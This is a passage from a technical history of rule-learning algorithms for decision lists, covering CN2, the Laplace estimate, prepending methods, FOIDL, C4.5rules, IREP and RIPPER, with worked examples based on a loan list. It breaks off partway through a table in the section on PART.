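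CN2 should have found no rules when all the training values were random. It found almost none in the data with eight values per attribute, but in similar data with two values per attribute its lists had an average size of 28. The two-value data allow more than a thousand rules with three conditions, each covering about 12 training examples. A 99% significance test lets through roughly one useless rule in a hundred, so a search this wide will find several that pass by luck. With eight values per attribute, a rule with three conditions covers less than one training example on average, which is too few to pass.

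### The Laplace estimate

Even where the significance test works, it only sets a minimum. Among the rules that pass, entropy still favours those that cover a few examples perfectly. Clark and Boswell illustrate this with three rules for a problem with two equally common classes, where [1000, 1] means that a rule covers 1,000 examples of one class and 1 of the other:

| Examples covered | Entropy | Likelihood-ratio score | Laplace estimate |
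|---|---|---|---|
| [1000, 1] | 0.011 | 1,372 | 99.8% |
| [5, 0] | 0 | 6.9 | 85.7% |
| [1, 0] | 0 | 1.4 | 66.7% |

The rule that covers [1000, 1], meaning 1000 examples of one class and 1 of another, is clearly the most trustworthy, but it has the worst entropy. A 99% significance test removes the rule that covers [1, 0], but the rule that covers [5, 0] just passes and is preferred to the [1000, 1] rule. A stricter test doesn't help much, because a rule that covers [8, 0] would pass even at the 99.9% level and be chosen over the [1000, 1] rule.

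Clark and Boswell replaced entropy with the Laplace estimate of a rule's accuracy on new examples:

(n_c + 1)/(n_tot + k)

Here n_tot is the number of examples the rule covers, n_c is the number of these in the predicted class, and k is the number of classes. The formula is equivalent to adding one imaginary example of each class to those the rule covers. For [5, 0] it gives 6/7, and for [1000, 1] it gives 1001/1003. The imaginary examples lower the estimate much more for a rule that covers five real examples than for one that covers a thousand. CN2 also checks that a rule's estimated accuracy is higher than the accuracy of predicting its class for every example.

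The Laplace estimate is a special case of the m-estimate, which adds m imaginary examples, divided among the classes in the proportions the user expects. Rule learners still use the m-estimate. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) sets m to 0.1 by default, which favours more specific rules.

Clark and Boswell compared the two scores on twelve datasets. With the significance test off, they trained on two thirds of each dataset, tested on the rest and averaged the results over 20 random splits. The Laplace estimate raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 percentage points, with gains on ten of the twelve datasets. The largest gain was from 52.5% to 70.6%, on data about how people balance a pole on a moving cart. The new lists were also shorter on average, and about as accurate as the trees built by C4.5, a successor to ID3.

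The two exceptions were breast cancer, where accuracy fell from 69.0% to 65.1%, and a small set of heart patients, where it fell from 63.9% to 62.3%. In both cases the new lists did worse than the default rule alone. Clark and Boswell confirmed this with 250 further runs and attributed it to overfitting.

With the Laplace estimate, the significance test has a different effect. CN2 tends to find its most general and reliable rules first, so a strict threshold doesn't change the early rules and only ends the list sooner. How this affects accuracy depends on how often the default rule is right. On the soybean data, which cover 19 plant diseases, the default is right on only 10% of plants, and a 99.5% threshold cut the list's accuracy from 82.7% to 57.5%. On the hepatitis data, where the default is right on 78% of patients, the same threshold halved the list's length and accuracy rose slightly,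 from 77.6% to 78.1%.

In *Extreme value correction*, Možina, Demšar and colleagues (2018) examined how well such estimates match a rule's true accuracy. They made 300 artificial datasets with known class probabilities and used a search like CN2's to find the best rule in each. When they scored rules by the share of correct examples, the search always returned a rule with an estimated accuracy of 100%, although the true accuracies ranged from 50% to 100%. When they used the m-estimate with m = 2, which is close to the Laplace estimate for two classes, the chosen rules were no more accurate on average, but the estimates tracked true accuracy to some extent, with a rank correlation of 0.61.

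Most of these estimates were still too high, with a typical error of 28 percentage points, compared with 35 for the plain share. A search that tries many candidates tends to pick one that did well on the training data by chance, and adding two imaginary examples cannot correct for the number of candidates tried. The accuracy beside each rule in a CN2 list is therefore likely to be too high.

### Learning rules without an order

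Clark and Boswell's other change allowed CN2 to learn unordered rules. The search stays the same, but the outer loop learns rules for one class at a time, as AQ does. When CN2 finds a rule, it removes the covered examples of that class and keeps those of the other classes.

When rules for different classes clash, CN2 adds up the class counts behind them. Clark and Boswell give the example of a large animal with a beak, feathers and two legs that does not fly. Three rules cover it, and their counts are for birds first and elephants second:

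- two legs and feathers: bird, [13, 0]
- large and does not fly: elephant, [2, 10]
- has a beak: bird, [20, 0]

The total is [35, 10], so CN2 predicts a bird.

Adding up counts also gives rules that cover many training examples a lot of influence. Lindgren and Boström describe an example covered by three rules. The first rule covers 12 positive and 3 negative training examples, the second covers 14 and 3, and the third covers 6 and 27. The totals are 32 positive and 33 negative, so CN2 predicts the negative class, even though two of the rules favour the positive class by at least four to one. A Bayesian calculation from the same counts favours the positive class.

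Lindgren and Boström's method gathers the training examples covered by the clashing rules and learns new rules from those examples alone. In their tests, rules clashed on 11 of 15 datasets, in 5% to 51% of predictions. The new method was more accurate than adding up counts on nine of those 11 datasets and tied on the other two. On a car-rating dataset, for example, accuracy rose from 78% to 87%. The drawback is that a prediction may then depend on a rule that is not in the printed set.

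In Clark and Boswell's tests, unordered CN2 was on average 2.0 points more accurate than ordered CN2, despite its crude way of settling clashes. Breast cancer, glass identification and the small set of heart patients accounted for about three quarters of the gain. On breast cancer, the unordered rules finally beat the default, scoring 73.0%. Clark and Boswell suggest that a poor rule does less damage when several rules contribute to a prediction.

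The unordered rule sets were also about twice as large. The next table gives averages over the twelve datasets, with size measured in conditions for rules and nodes for trees:

| Version | Accuracy | Size | Accuracy with 99.5% test | Size with 99.5% test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered, entropy | 67.7% | 68 | 67.0% | 6 |
| Ordered, Laplace | 74.0% | 50 | 70.1% | 27 |
| Unordered, Laplace | 76.1% | 110 | 73.6% | 37 |
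| C4.5 tree | 74.6% | 28 | – | – |

The doubling applies when the significance test is off. With the test on, the unordered rules had 37 conditions and were 73.6% accurate, so they were smaller than the ordered lists learned without the test and almost as accurate.

### The argument over order

In 1989, Clark and Niblett acknowledged that ordered and unordered rules both have drawbacks for the reader, but thought that the ordered form had practical advantages because its predictions follow from the rules by logic alone.

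By 1991, Clark and Boswell were putting more emphasis on the disadvantage of order. They give the start of a list that classifies animals:

- if it has feathers, it is a bird
- otherwise, if it has two legs, it is a human

The second rule is false when read alone, because birds have two legs too. Clark and Boswell considered this dependence on earlier rules a significant disadvantage, especially in long lists, because experts usually have to check rules before anyone uses them.

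In an unordered set, the second rule would have to be "two legs and no feathers", and such extra conditions are one reason unordered sets are larger. An expert can then judge each rule separately, but a correct rule can still be outvoted. As Yang and van Leeuwen point out, unordered CN2 deals with overlaps between rules only after training.

The better choice therefore depends partly on whether people want to check the rules or the predictions, and on how often the rules conflict. Researchers later measured how much of a list a person must read to explain one prediction. Orange's *CN2 Rule Induction* tool lets the user choose ordered or unordered rules. Unordered rules have a clear advantage when the aim is only to describe one class. *Approximating Parameter Regions for Multistationarity and Multistability in Mass-Action Systems* (2026) uses an unordered CN2 search to describe when a model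 of chemical reactions has more than one steady state. It learns rules for that class alone, so the rules may overlap but cannot conflict.

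## 1993 to 2003: Adding, removing and moving rules

CN2 and Rivest's algorithm add each new rule at the end of the list. From 1993, several researchers tried adding rules elsewhere, most often at the front. The loan list from the first section shows why a rule's position matters.

### What each change does

An input reaches a rule only if no earlier rule matches it. Adding or deleting a rule can therefore affect only the inputs that reach that rule's position and match its conditions. All other inputs get the same decision from the same rule as before.

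A rule placed after the default never fires, because the default applies to every input that reaches it. *The Design and Evaluation of a Rule Induction Algorithm* (Van Horn and Martinez, 1993) describes a program that can insert rules anywhere before the default.

A rule placed just before the default can take inputs only from the default, since any input that meets an earlier rule's conditions has already stopped there. Suppose the lender adds a rule in this position that refuses applicants with large debts. It applies to 10 of the default's 40 applicants, 6 of whom should be refused. The default granted all 10 a loan, so the new rule corrects 6 errors and introduces 4, and the list is now right on 86 applicants instead of 84. The new rule improves the list even though it is right on only 60% of these applicants, because the default was right on only 40% of them. Van Horn and Martinez measure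 any insertion this way, by subtracting the number of new errors from the number of old errors corrected.

A rule placed first captures every input that meets its conditions, so it can override any other rule. Suppose 5 of the high-income applicants whom R2 captures also have large debts, and all 5 deserve loans. If the debt rule comes first, the list wrongly predicts refusal for them and is right on only 81 applicants. Any overlap with R1 or R3 doesn't affect accuracy, because those rules also predict refusal.

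When the lender deletes a rule, each applicant the rule captured passes to the next rule whose conditions they meet, or to the default if there is none. The list stays exhaustive because it still has its default. Without R3, its 10 applicants all go to the default, which grants them loans and classifies 3 of them correctly, whereas R3 classified 7 correctly. The list then classifies 80 applicants correctly, and the default's share of applicants rises from 40% to 50%.

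If R1 were deleted, its 20 applicants would pass to R2, R3 or the default. Suppose 5 have high incomes, so R2 grants them loans, which is right for only 1. Another 6 are new to their jobs, and R3 correctly refuses them all. The other 9 reach the default, which grants them loans and is right for 1. The list would then make 74 correct decisions, with a default share of 49%.

Moving a rule can change decisions only for inputs that meet both its conditions and those of a rule it moves past. If R1 and R2 swap places, only the 5 applicants with both a missed payment and a high income get a different decision. R1 was right about 4 of them and R2 is right about 1, so the number of correct decisions falls by 3, to 81. Swapping two neighbouring rules changes no decision if both predict the same class or if no input can meet the conditions of both.

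The next table shows how many applicants each rule captures, with the number of correct decisions in brackets.

| Change | R1 | R2 | R3 | Debt rule | Default | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 (18) | 30 (27) | 10 (7) | – | 40 (32) | 84 |
| Add the debt rule before the default | 20 (18) | 30 (27) | 10 (7) | 10 (6) | 30 (28) | 86 |
| Delete R3 | 20 (18) | 30 (27) | – | – | 50 (35) | 80 |
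| Delete R1 | – | 35 (28) | 16 (13) | – | 49 (33) | 74 |
| Swap R1 and R2 | 15 (14) | 35 (28) | 10 (7) | – | 40 (32) | 81 |

An input goes to the default exactly when it meets no rule's conditions. Deleting a rule leaves fewer conditions an input could meet, so it can never raise the rule share, and adding a rule can never lower it. Reordering the rules above the default does not change the rule share, because the same inputs reach the default in any order.

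Rule share and accuracy can also change independently. R2 and the default both grant loans, so R2 affects a decision only when R3 would otherwise reject someone with a high income. If none of the 30 applicants R2 covers is new to their job, deleting R2 changes none of the 100 decisions, but the rule share falls from 60% to 30%. Those 30 applicants still get loans, but a high income is no longer the stated reason.

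### Testing whether a rule can ever fire

A rule is useless if earlier rules capture every input that meets its conditions. This is easy to see when a single earlier rule captures them all. For example, a rule for people with a missed payment and a high income would never fire if it came after R1. It is harder to see when several earlier rules each capture only some of the inputs.

If a rule has captured even one past applicant, it can fire. If it hasn't, it can still fire if some possible input makes the capture formula from the first section true. For the default rule, that formula consists only of the negated conditions of all the other rules. Deciding whether any input can make a formula true is called the satisfiability problem, or SAT. Programs called SAT solvers either find such an input or prove that none exists. An input found by the solver gives the lender an example of an applicant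 the rule would capture. If none exists, the lender can delete the rule without changing any decision.

Siala and colleagues use a similar test for pairs of rules, which overlap if some permissible input meets the conditions of both. They wrote the test for unordered rule sets, but it is also useful for lists, because two neighbouring rules that do not overlap can be swapped without changing any prediction.

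*SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) proves that it is NP-complete to decide whether a list can ever predict a given class. The proof turns any formula made of clauses joined by "and" into a decision list. Each clause becomes a rule that fires when everything in the clause is false, and all these rules predict 0. The default predicts 1. For example, the formula (x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂) ∧ ¬x₂, where ∨ means "or", becomes

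(¬x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, 0), (x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, 0), (x₂, 0), (true, 1)

An input reaches the default exactly when it makes every clause true. In this example, the first two rules capture every input where x₂ is false, and the third captures the rest. The default can never fire, so the formula has no solution.

A fast method that worked for the default of every list would therefore solve every SAT problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP. Rules with three conditions are enough to make the problem hard, but fast methods exist if every variable is either true or false and no rule has more than two conditions. The hardness result applies to the worst case, and solvers are often much faster. In their 2025 audit of rule-learning software, Siala and colleagues usually needed only a few seconds to find a model's redundant rules.

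### Building a list from the bottom up

Webb and Brkic (1993), in *Learning Decision Lists by Prepending Inferred Rules*, proposed adding each new rule to the front of the list, which they called prepending. Yuret and Türe (2006), in *Learning Morphological Disambiguation Rules for Turkish*, describe a simple variant, the Greedy Prepend Algorithm:

1. Start with a default rule that predicts the most common class in the training data.
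2. Look for the rule that would most increase the number of correct training examples if placed at the front.
3. If it would increase the number at all, add it to the front and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop.

Suppose the algorithm can choose only from the three conditions in the loan list and, as before, none of R2's 30 applicants is new to their job. The default "grant" is right on 64 of the 100 applicants. Refusing people with missed payments corrects 18 errors and makes 2, which raises the total to 80. Refusing people with under a year in the job then corrects 7 errors and makes 3, for a total of 84. Granting loans to everyone with a high income would now correct 1 error and make 4, so the algorithm stops with this list:

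- under a year in the job: refuse
- missed payment: refuse
- default: grant

This list has two rules instead of three and makes the same 100 decisions as the original. It needs no rule for "grant" because the default predicts that class and no application that the original list grants matches a refusal rule. But the default now decides 70 applications instead of 40, so fewer successful applicants get a positive reason.

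Prepending also makes exceptions easier to handle. If a learner that appends rules begins with a general rule, no later rule can override it. The learner must add conditions to the general rule to exclude the exceptions, or misclassify them. A learner that prepends can leave the general rule unchanged and put rules for the exceptions in front of it.

Prepending works best if the learner finds general rules before specific ones. Mooney and Califf (1995), in *Induction of First-Order Decision Lists*, report Webb and Brkic's argument that general rules belong near the end of the list and that most scoring methods find them first. The Laplace estimate, which Webb and Brkic used, tends to do so, whereas entropy often favours narrow rules. If a learner found narrow rules first, prepending could put broad rules in front that override them.

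Webb and Brkic reported that prepending produced smaller and more accurate classifiers than appending in most of their tests. In *Recent Progress in Learning Decision Lists by Prepending Inferred Rules*, Webb (1994) added that the new algorithm was also usually faster.

How an algorithm searches for each rule matters, as well as where it places the rule. Webb and Brkic's program used the OPUS search method, which is guaranteed to find the rule with the best score. Yuret and Türe found OPUS too slow for a million training examples, so their algorithm only tries adding one condition to a rule already in the list. They warn that it can miss a better rule that needs two new conditions. Suppose the right answer is 1 when exactly one of x₁ and x₂ is true, and all four combinations are equally common. The default rule is right on half of the combinations. Any rule with one condition would correct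 as many errors as it makes, so the algorithm stops with only the default and never tries x₁ ∧ ¬x₂, which would help.

Van Horn and Martinez's program, BBG, starts with the same default but can insert a rule anywhere above it. At each step it looks for the rule and position with the highest score, which is the number of errors removed divided by the rule's size. A rule's size is its number of conditions plus one. The debt rule would remove 2 errors overall and has a size of 2, so it would score 1. If it needed four conditions to remove the same 2 errors, its size would be 5 and its score 0.4.

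Unless identical training examples have different classes, BBG can always reduce its training errors by adding a rule to the front of the list that matches every attribute of a misclassified example. This rule corrects the example but affects only inputs identical to it, so it merely memorises the example. BBG therefore produces a series of increasingly long lists, estimates the true error of each from its size and training errors, and picks one. On 1,050 artificial datasets, it was much more accurate on average than C4.5's decision trees when rules suited the problem, and at least as accurate when trees did.

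### Exceptions first: the English past tense

Mooney and Califf applied prepending to the past tense of English verbs, which has a general rule and many exceptions. Their program, FOIDL, learns rules that transform a word rather than assign it to one of a fixed set of classes.

FOIDL first learns the rule "add 'ed'". The rule is wrong for many verbs, but FOIDL keeps it because rules added later will come before it and can handle those verbs. FOIDL then sets aside the verbs that the rule gets right and looks for a rule for the rest.

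The next candidate rule is "add 'd'", which would turn "act" into "actd" if placed at the front of the list. FOIDL therefore adds conditions until the new rule no longer gives wrong answers for verbs that the list already gets right. The resulting rule, "if the word ends in 'e', add 'd'", goes at the front.

This requirement can be too strict. Changing a final "y" to "ied" works for most verbs that end in "y", but it spoils a few that were right before, such as "delay". FOIDL accepts such a rule if it is accurate enough, and returns the spoiled verbs to the pool so that rules learned later can correct them. With the threshold at 50%, each rule accepted this way fixes more verbs than it spoils. FOIDL memorises any verbs it finds no good rule for, and puts them at the top of the list as individual exceptions.

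From 250 training verbs in ordinary spelling, it learned this list, leaving out the memorised verbs:

1. If the word ends in "ep", replace "ep" with "pt" (sleep, slept).
2. If it ends in "ry", replace "y" with "ied".
3. If it ends in "ly", replace "y" with "ied".
4. If it starts with "s" and ends in "m", add "med" (slam, slammed).
5. If it ends in "ur", add "red" (occur, occurred).
6. If it ends in "e", add "d".
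7. Otherwise, add "ed".

The list is easy to check, and it contains mistakes. Unless FOIDL has memorised "step", the first rule turns it into "stpt", and no later rule can prevent this. The fourth rule turns "seem" into "seemmed".

Without an order, the general rule is much harder to express. FOIL, the program FOIDL is based on, cannot put exceptions first or state a condition such as "does not end in 'e'". It therefore learned separate "add 'ed'" rules for words ending in "b", words ending in "d" and so on, and the programs it produced had more than 40 rules.

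Mooney and Califf tested FOIDL on 1,390 pairs of present and past verb forms, averaging the results over 10 trials with 500 test verbs each. On phonetic spellings, the best result of SPA, an earlier system based on decision trees, was 82.8% accuracy with 500 training verbs. FOIDL beat that with 100. IFOIL, a version of FOIDL that doesn't build decision lists, did little better than a neural network from earlier research, which suggests that much of FOIDL's success came from the ordered lists. The comparison isn't perfect, since IFOIL also lacked FOIL's methods for handling noise.

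When the data contained only regular verbs, FOIL and IFOIL both exceeded 90% accuracy with 500 training verbs, and FOIDL's advantage was less apparent, as expected if its benefit comes from handling exceptions. FOIDL's rule counts also exclude the verbs it memorised, an average of 38 per trial with 500 training verbs, so its full lists were longer than those counts. FOIDL was also slower, taking about 18 hours, while FOIL took 48 minutes on a computer roughly twice as fast.

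### Rules that work in any position

Segal and Etzioni (1994), in *Learning Decision Lists Using Homogeneous Rules*, instead looked for rules whose accuracy doesn't depend on their position in the list. R3 in the loan list isn't such a rule, because it is right on 70% of the applicants it captures, but on 81% once the lender deletes R1.

Segal and Etzioni show how large this effect can be. Suppose two rules each cover half the examples and are each right on 80% of them. If the rules don't overlap, they cover every example and the list is right on 80%. If 40% of all examples meet the conditions of both rules, the second rule decides only 10% of all examples, and it could be wrong on all of them. The rules are then right on 40 of every 60 examples they decide, or 67%.

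They call a rule homogeneous if adding further conditions never changes its accuracy. Earlier rules can then take away some of its inputs without making it more or less reliable on the others. R2 is not homogeneous. It is right on 28 of the 35 applicants with high incomes (80%), but on only 1 of the 5 who have also missed a payment. A rule that is always right is homogeneous, which is why Rivest's algorithm doesn't have this problem.

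Any decision list can be converted into an equivalent one by splitting its rules until all are homogeneous. Each split makes two copies of a rule, adding a test to one and its negation to the other. The new list can be much longer, since splitting on ten further yes-or-no tests could turn one rule into as many as 1,024.

Segal and Etzioni also prove that a list is as accurate as possible if it contains the most accurate homogeneous rule covering each example and sorts these rules from most to least accurate. To do better, another list would have to classify some example with a more accurate homogeneous rule. But the most accurate one covering that example is already in the list, and no rule before it is less accurate.

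If rules are exactly homogeneous and each is right more than half the time, their order makes no difference. Two such rules that predict different classes cannot overlap, because each would have to be right on more than half of the inputs they share. A reader can then check each rule separately, which Clark and Boswell had found lacking in ordered lists.

In practice, a learner has to judge homogeneity from limited data. Segal and Etzioni's program, BruteDL, searches systematically through rules up to a set length and keeps the best homogeneous rule for each example. It then sorts the rules by their Laplace estimates and adds a default rule that predicts the most common class. They compared it with C4, a decision tree program, on 12 datasets. For nine, they averaged the results over ten random splits, training on 70% of the data each time. The other three, the MONK's problems, came with fixed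 training and test sets.

BruteDL was more accurate than C4 on five datasets, less accurate on five and tied on two. It scored 100% on the first MONK's problem, where C4 scored 81%. That problem has an "exactly one of these" pattern, which is hard to find by considering one condition at a time. On glass identification, BruteDL scored 62% and C4 69%, because BruteDL searched only rules with up to three conditions.

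BruteDL also rejected some good rules. It drops a rule if any narrower version differs significantly in accuracy, and each test has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm. If it ran 100 independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰, or 39%. A much stricter threshold raised accuracy on breast cancer from 68.7% to 72.2%, but lowered it on primary tumours from 39.9% to 34.8%. Segal and Etzioni concluded that they needed a more stable test.

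### When prepending gives shorter lists

Newlands and Webb (2003), in *Alternative Strategies For Decision List Construction*, compared known ways of building decision lists with new variations. The new variations start with a default rule for the most common class and insert new rules before it. All the strategies gave similar accuracy, but two needed significantly fewer rules than the others, and one of these was also much faster. Prepending produced lists up to about ten times shorter than CN2's.

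That is the largest difference they found, and it is not typical. The case for better accuracy also weakened over time. The 1993 and 1994 papers reported higher accuracy in most tests, but on the web page *Prepending*, Webb now claims only shorter lists and less computation, "without any general increase in prediction error".

Prepending should save the most rules when one class is common enough to be a good default and the other classes are exceptions that a few conditions can describe. It saves little when there is no general pattern to start from, or when the exceptions have nothing in common and each needs its own rule.

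Even a prepended list can be very long. Yuret and Türe used their algorithm to work out the grammatical form of Turkish words from the surrounding text, with a separate list for each of 126 grammatical features. The lists averaged 266 rules, and the longest had 6,145. One of their short examples is used to test whether a word is a determiner, such as "many". The default is "yes", but an earlier rule gives "no" for the word "çok", which often means "very". A rule before that one gives "yes" for "çok" if the next word has a certain ending. Together, the 126 lists gave the right form for 96% of test words.

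## 1994 to 1998: Pruning rules, ordering classes and choosing the default

CN2 and the prepending programs control the length of a list mainly by deciding when to stop adding rules. Several programs of the 1990s instead learned too many rules or conditions and then pruned the ones that fitted only chance patterns in the training data. These programs also needed a way to order the rules and choose the default class.

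### C4.5rules: from a tree to a list

Quinlan (1987), in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, proposed turning a decision tree into rules and then simplifying them. The result was usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases. C4.5rules, which belongs to Quinlan's tree program C4.5, works this way. Its documentation, *A guide to the verbose output of the C4.5 production rule generator*, and Frank and Witten, in *Generating Accurate Rule Sets Without Global Optimization*, describe these stages:

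1. Grow a full, unpruned tree and turn each path from the root to a leaf into a rule.
2. Drop conditions from each rule, one at a time, as long as this lowers its estimated error rate.
3. Choose a subset of the rules for each class.
4. Put the classes in order, starting with the one whose rules give the fewest false positives, which are examples they wrongly assign to that class.
5. Make the default the class with the most training examples that no rule covers.
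6. Delete further rules, one by one, as long as this reduces errors on the training data.

For step 2, the guide gives a rule's estimated error rate as (errors + 1) / (examples covered + 2). This is one minus the Laplace estimate for two classes.

In the loan list, R3 refuses applicants who are new to their jobs. If the list is written as a tree, the path to this refusal is "no missed payment, no high income, under a year in the job". The rule covers 10 applicants and is wrong about 3, so its estimated error rate is 4/12, or 33%. Suppose, as in the previous section, that another 6 applicants are new to their jobs but have missed a payment, and that refusal is right for all 6. Suppose also that nobody with a high income is new to their job. Without the condition "no missed payment", the rule covers 16 applicants and is still wrong about 3. The estimate falls to 4/18, or 22%, so C4.5rules drops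 the condition.

Unlike the tree, the rules need an order and a default. Step 2 creates overlaps, because a rule with fewer conditions covers more inputs, and step 3 creates gaps by discarding whole rules.

Putting the class with the fewest false positives first makes sense because no later rule can correct an early mistake. R1 and R3 together wrongly refuse 5 applicants, while R2 by itself covers 35 and wrongly approves 7, so C4.5rules would put the refusal rules first. Keeping each class's rules together also helps the reader. Wu, Kumar and colleagues (2007) point out in *Top 10 algorithms in data mining* that a tree usually scatters the information about one class across many branches.

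The main drawback of C4.5rules is that it is slow. In an experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, going from 10,000 to 100,000 cases raised the time to build a tree from 1.4 to 61 seconds, but the time to make rules rose from 32 seconds to 2.7 hours. Cohen (1995) explains in *Fast Effective Rule Induction* that, with noisy data, the number of leaves in an unpruned tree grows in proportion to the number of examples, so C4.5rules starts with far too many rules and has to search for the few worth keeping. Its commercial successor, C5.0, was much faster and replaced the ordered list with a vote among all the rules that match a case.

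### IREP: pruning each rule at once

Reduced error pruning, an older method, splits the training data into a growing set and a pruning set. It learns rules that overfit the growing set, then repeatedly deletes the condition or rule whose removal most reduces errors on the pruning set. On noisy data, its running time can grow with the fourth power of the number of examples, so doubling the data can multiply the running time by 16. Fürnkranz notes that much of this time is spent learning rules that the program later deletes.

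In 1994 Johannes Fürnkranz and Gerhard Widmer introduced IREP, or incremental reduced error pruning, which prunes each rule before learning the next. Cohen's version learns rules for one class as follows:

1. Randomly put two thirds of the uncovered examples in the growing set and the rest in the pruning set.
2. Start a rule with no conditions and keep adding the condition with the highest information gain, until the rule covers no negative examples in the growing set.
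3. Try deleting the last condition, the last two, and so on, and keep the version that scores best on the pruning set.
4. If this rule is wrong on more than half of the pruning examples it covers, discard it and stop. Otherwise add it to the end of the list, remove all the examples it covers and, if any positive examples remain, go back to step 1.

Suppose a rule covers t₀ examples, p₀ of them positive, and a new condition reduces these numbers to t₁ and p₁. The information gain is

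p₁ × (log₂(p₁/t₁) − log₂(p₀/t₀)).

Of the 100 loan applicants, 36 deserve a refusal. "Missed payment" covers 20 applicants, 18 of whom deserve a refusal, so its gain is 18 × (log₂ 0.90 − log₂ 0.36) = 23.8. "Under a year in the job" covers 16, 13 of whom deserve a refusal, so its gain is 15.3. IREP would pick "missed payment" if all 100 applicants were in the growing set.

In step 3, IREP scores a rule by

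(p + (N − n))/(P + N),

where the pruning set has P positive and N negative examples, and the rule covers p and n of them. This is the accuracy of a list that contains only this rule and a negative default. The measure penalises a rule for every positive example it misses, even though later rules might cover those examples.

Cohen found a case where this causes errors that more data does not fix. Given noise-free examples of the function "a and b, or a and c, or a and d and e", IREP had an error rate of 9.5% whether it learned from 100 examples or 100,000. The five variables allow 32 inputs. The rule "a and b" covers 8 of them, all positive, while "a" alone covers 13 positive and 3 negative inputs. P and N are fixed, so only p − n matters. It is 8 for the longer rule and 10 for the shorter one, so IREP deletes b. The rule "a" is wrong on 3 of the 32 inputs, or 9.4%, which is almost exactly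 the error Cohen measured.

### RIPPER's three changes

Cohen made three changes to IREP and called the result RIPPER, for "repeated incremental pruning to produce error reduction". The first was a new pruning measure:

(p − n)/(p + n)

"A and b" now scores 1 and "a" scores 0.63, so RIPPER keeps b. The measure ranks rules by their accuracy on the pruning examples they cover. As in CN2, this has the weakness that a rule covering only one example gets a perfect score if that example is positive. Weka's *Class JRip*, the documentation for a later version of RIPPER, instead gives the measure as (p + 1)/(p + n + 2), the Laplace estimate for two classes.

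The second change concerns when to stop adding rules. IREP stops at the first rule that seems to be wrong more than half the time, but a narrow rule may cover only a few pruning examples. Suppose a rule is right 80% of the time and covers three pruning examples. It has a 10% chance of getting at least two wrong, which would make IREP stop. If a class needs ten such rules, the chance of stopping too early is about 67%.

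RIPPER instead uses the list's description length. This is the number of bits needed to write down the rules, plus the number needed to record which training examples they get wrong. A rule earns its place if it saves more bits in corrections than it takes to write. Writing a rule that uses k of n possible conditions takes

k log₂(n/k) + (n − k) log₂(n/(n − k))

bits, plus a few to state k. For two conditions out of 20, the formula gives 9.4 bits. RIPPER halves the cost of the rules to allow for attributes that carry the same information.

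RIPPER computes the total description length after adding each rule. It stops when the total is more than 64 bits above the lowest so far, or when no positive examples remain. The 64-bit allowance lets it continue past a rule that doesn't help, in case a later one does. It then goes through the rules from last to first and deletes those whose removal shortens the description. C4.5rules also uses description length, to choose its rules in step 3. Quinlan (1995), in *MDL and Categorical Theories (Continued)*, reported that a new way of counting the bits improved accuracy slightly on 25 datasets.

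The third change is an optimisation pass over the finished rules. IREP prunes its first rule before it has learned any others, so the rule may be a poor fit for the list that follows. RIPPER takes each rule in turn, in the order it learned them, and makes two alternatives:

- a replacement, grown from a rule with no conditions
- a revision, grown by adding conditions to the existing rule

RIPPER prunes both the replacement and the revision to minimise the whole rule set's errors on the pruning data. It then keeps whichever of the original, the replacement and the revision gives the shortest description. If any positive examples are still uncovered at the end, RIPPER learns more rules for them. It can repeat the whole pass, and Weka's version makes two passes by default.

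### How RIPPER compared with C4.5rules

Cohen tested each version against C4.5rules on 37 datasets with between 57 and 5,000 training examples. For datasets without a separate test set, Cohen averaged ten runs of tenfold cross-validation, which tests on each tenth of the data in turn after training on the rest. The last column below shows the average ratio of each version's error rate to that of C4.5rules, so lower is better.

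| Version | Better than C4.5rules | Worse | Tied | Average error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IREP | 11 | 23 | 3 | 1.13 |
| With the new measure and stopping rule | 16 | 21 | 0 | 1.06 |
| RIPPER, one optimisation pass | 20 | 15 | 2 | 1.01 |
| RIPPER, two passes | 21 | 15 | 1 | 0.99 |

The ratios leave out a mushroom dataset, where C4.5rules had an error rate of only 0.2% and IREP's 3.1% would have distorted the average. Each change helped, but even with two passes RIPPER was not significantly more accurate than C4.5rules. Ten of the 37 datasets are versions of one task, sorting news texts by topic, so the datasets are not all independent. When Cohen grouped similar datasets, the final ratio was 1.01.

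RIPPER's clear advantage was speed. On 500,000 artificial examples with 20% noise, it took 61 minutes with two passes. Cohen estimated from smaller samples that C4.5rules would need 79 years.

The optimisation pass may help less than the table suggests. In *A Simple, Fast, and Effective Rule Learner* (1999), Cohen and Singer ran RIPPER with and without it on 32 problems. On 16 problems from Cohen's earlier work, the pass cut the average error from 16.7% to 15.7%. On the other 16, the error fell only from 17.83% to 17.75%. Cohen had arrived at the pass "after some experimentation", so it may have suited the earlier problems better.

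### Rarest class first

RIPPER first sorts the classes from rarest to most common. It learns rules that separate the rarest class from all the others, removes every example those rules cover, and moves on to the next rarest. When only the most common class is left, RIPPER makes it the default and learns no rules for it.

With this order, the learner needs no rules for the largest class, which might otherwise require many. The order also prevents examples of rare classes from being removed before the learner reaches those classes. Suppose 100 examples fall into classes of 80, 15 and 5. A learner that started with the largest class might find a rule that covers all 80 examples of that class and 4 of the 5 rarest. The rule would be 95% accurate, but removing the examples it covers would leave only one example of the rarest class to learn from. Starting with the rarest class makes all 5 available.

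This is a disadvantage for readers who want a reason for a common prediction. In the loan data, refusals are the rarer class, so RIPPER could learn R1 and R3 but never R2. Every successful applicant would then get a loan by default, without a positive reason.

This arrangement suits a lender that grants most applications, because applicants mainly want reasons for refusals, and each refusal comes with a rule. But if the lender refused most applicants, RIPPER with the same settings would learn rules only for granting loans and would make every refusal by default, so refused applicants would get no specific reason.

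### PART: rules from partial trees

Frank and Witten argued in 1998 that a learner doesn't need RIPPER's optimisation pass, or the later stages of C4.5rules, to find good rules. They also identified a problem with pruning each rule immediately, which they call "hasty generalization". Their example has two attributes, a and b, and a pruning set of 110 examples:

| Rule | Positive examples | Negative examples |
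|---|---|---|
| If a, predict positive | 30 | 5 |
| If not a, but b, predict positive | 66 | 6 |
| If neither, predict negative | 0 | 3 |

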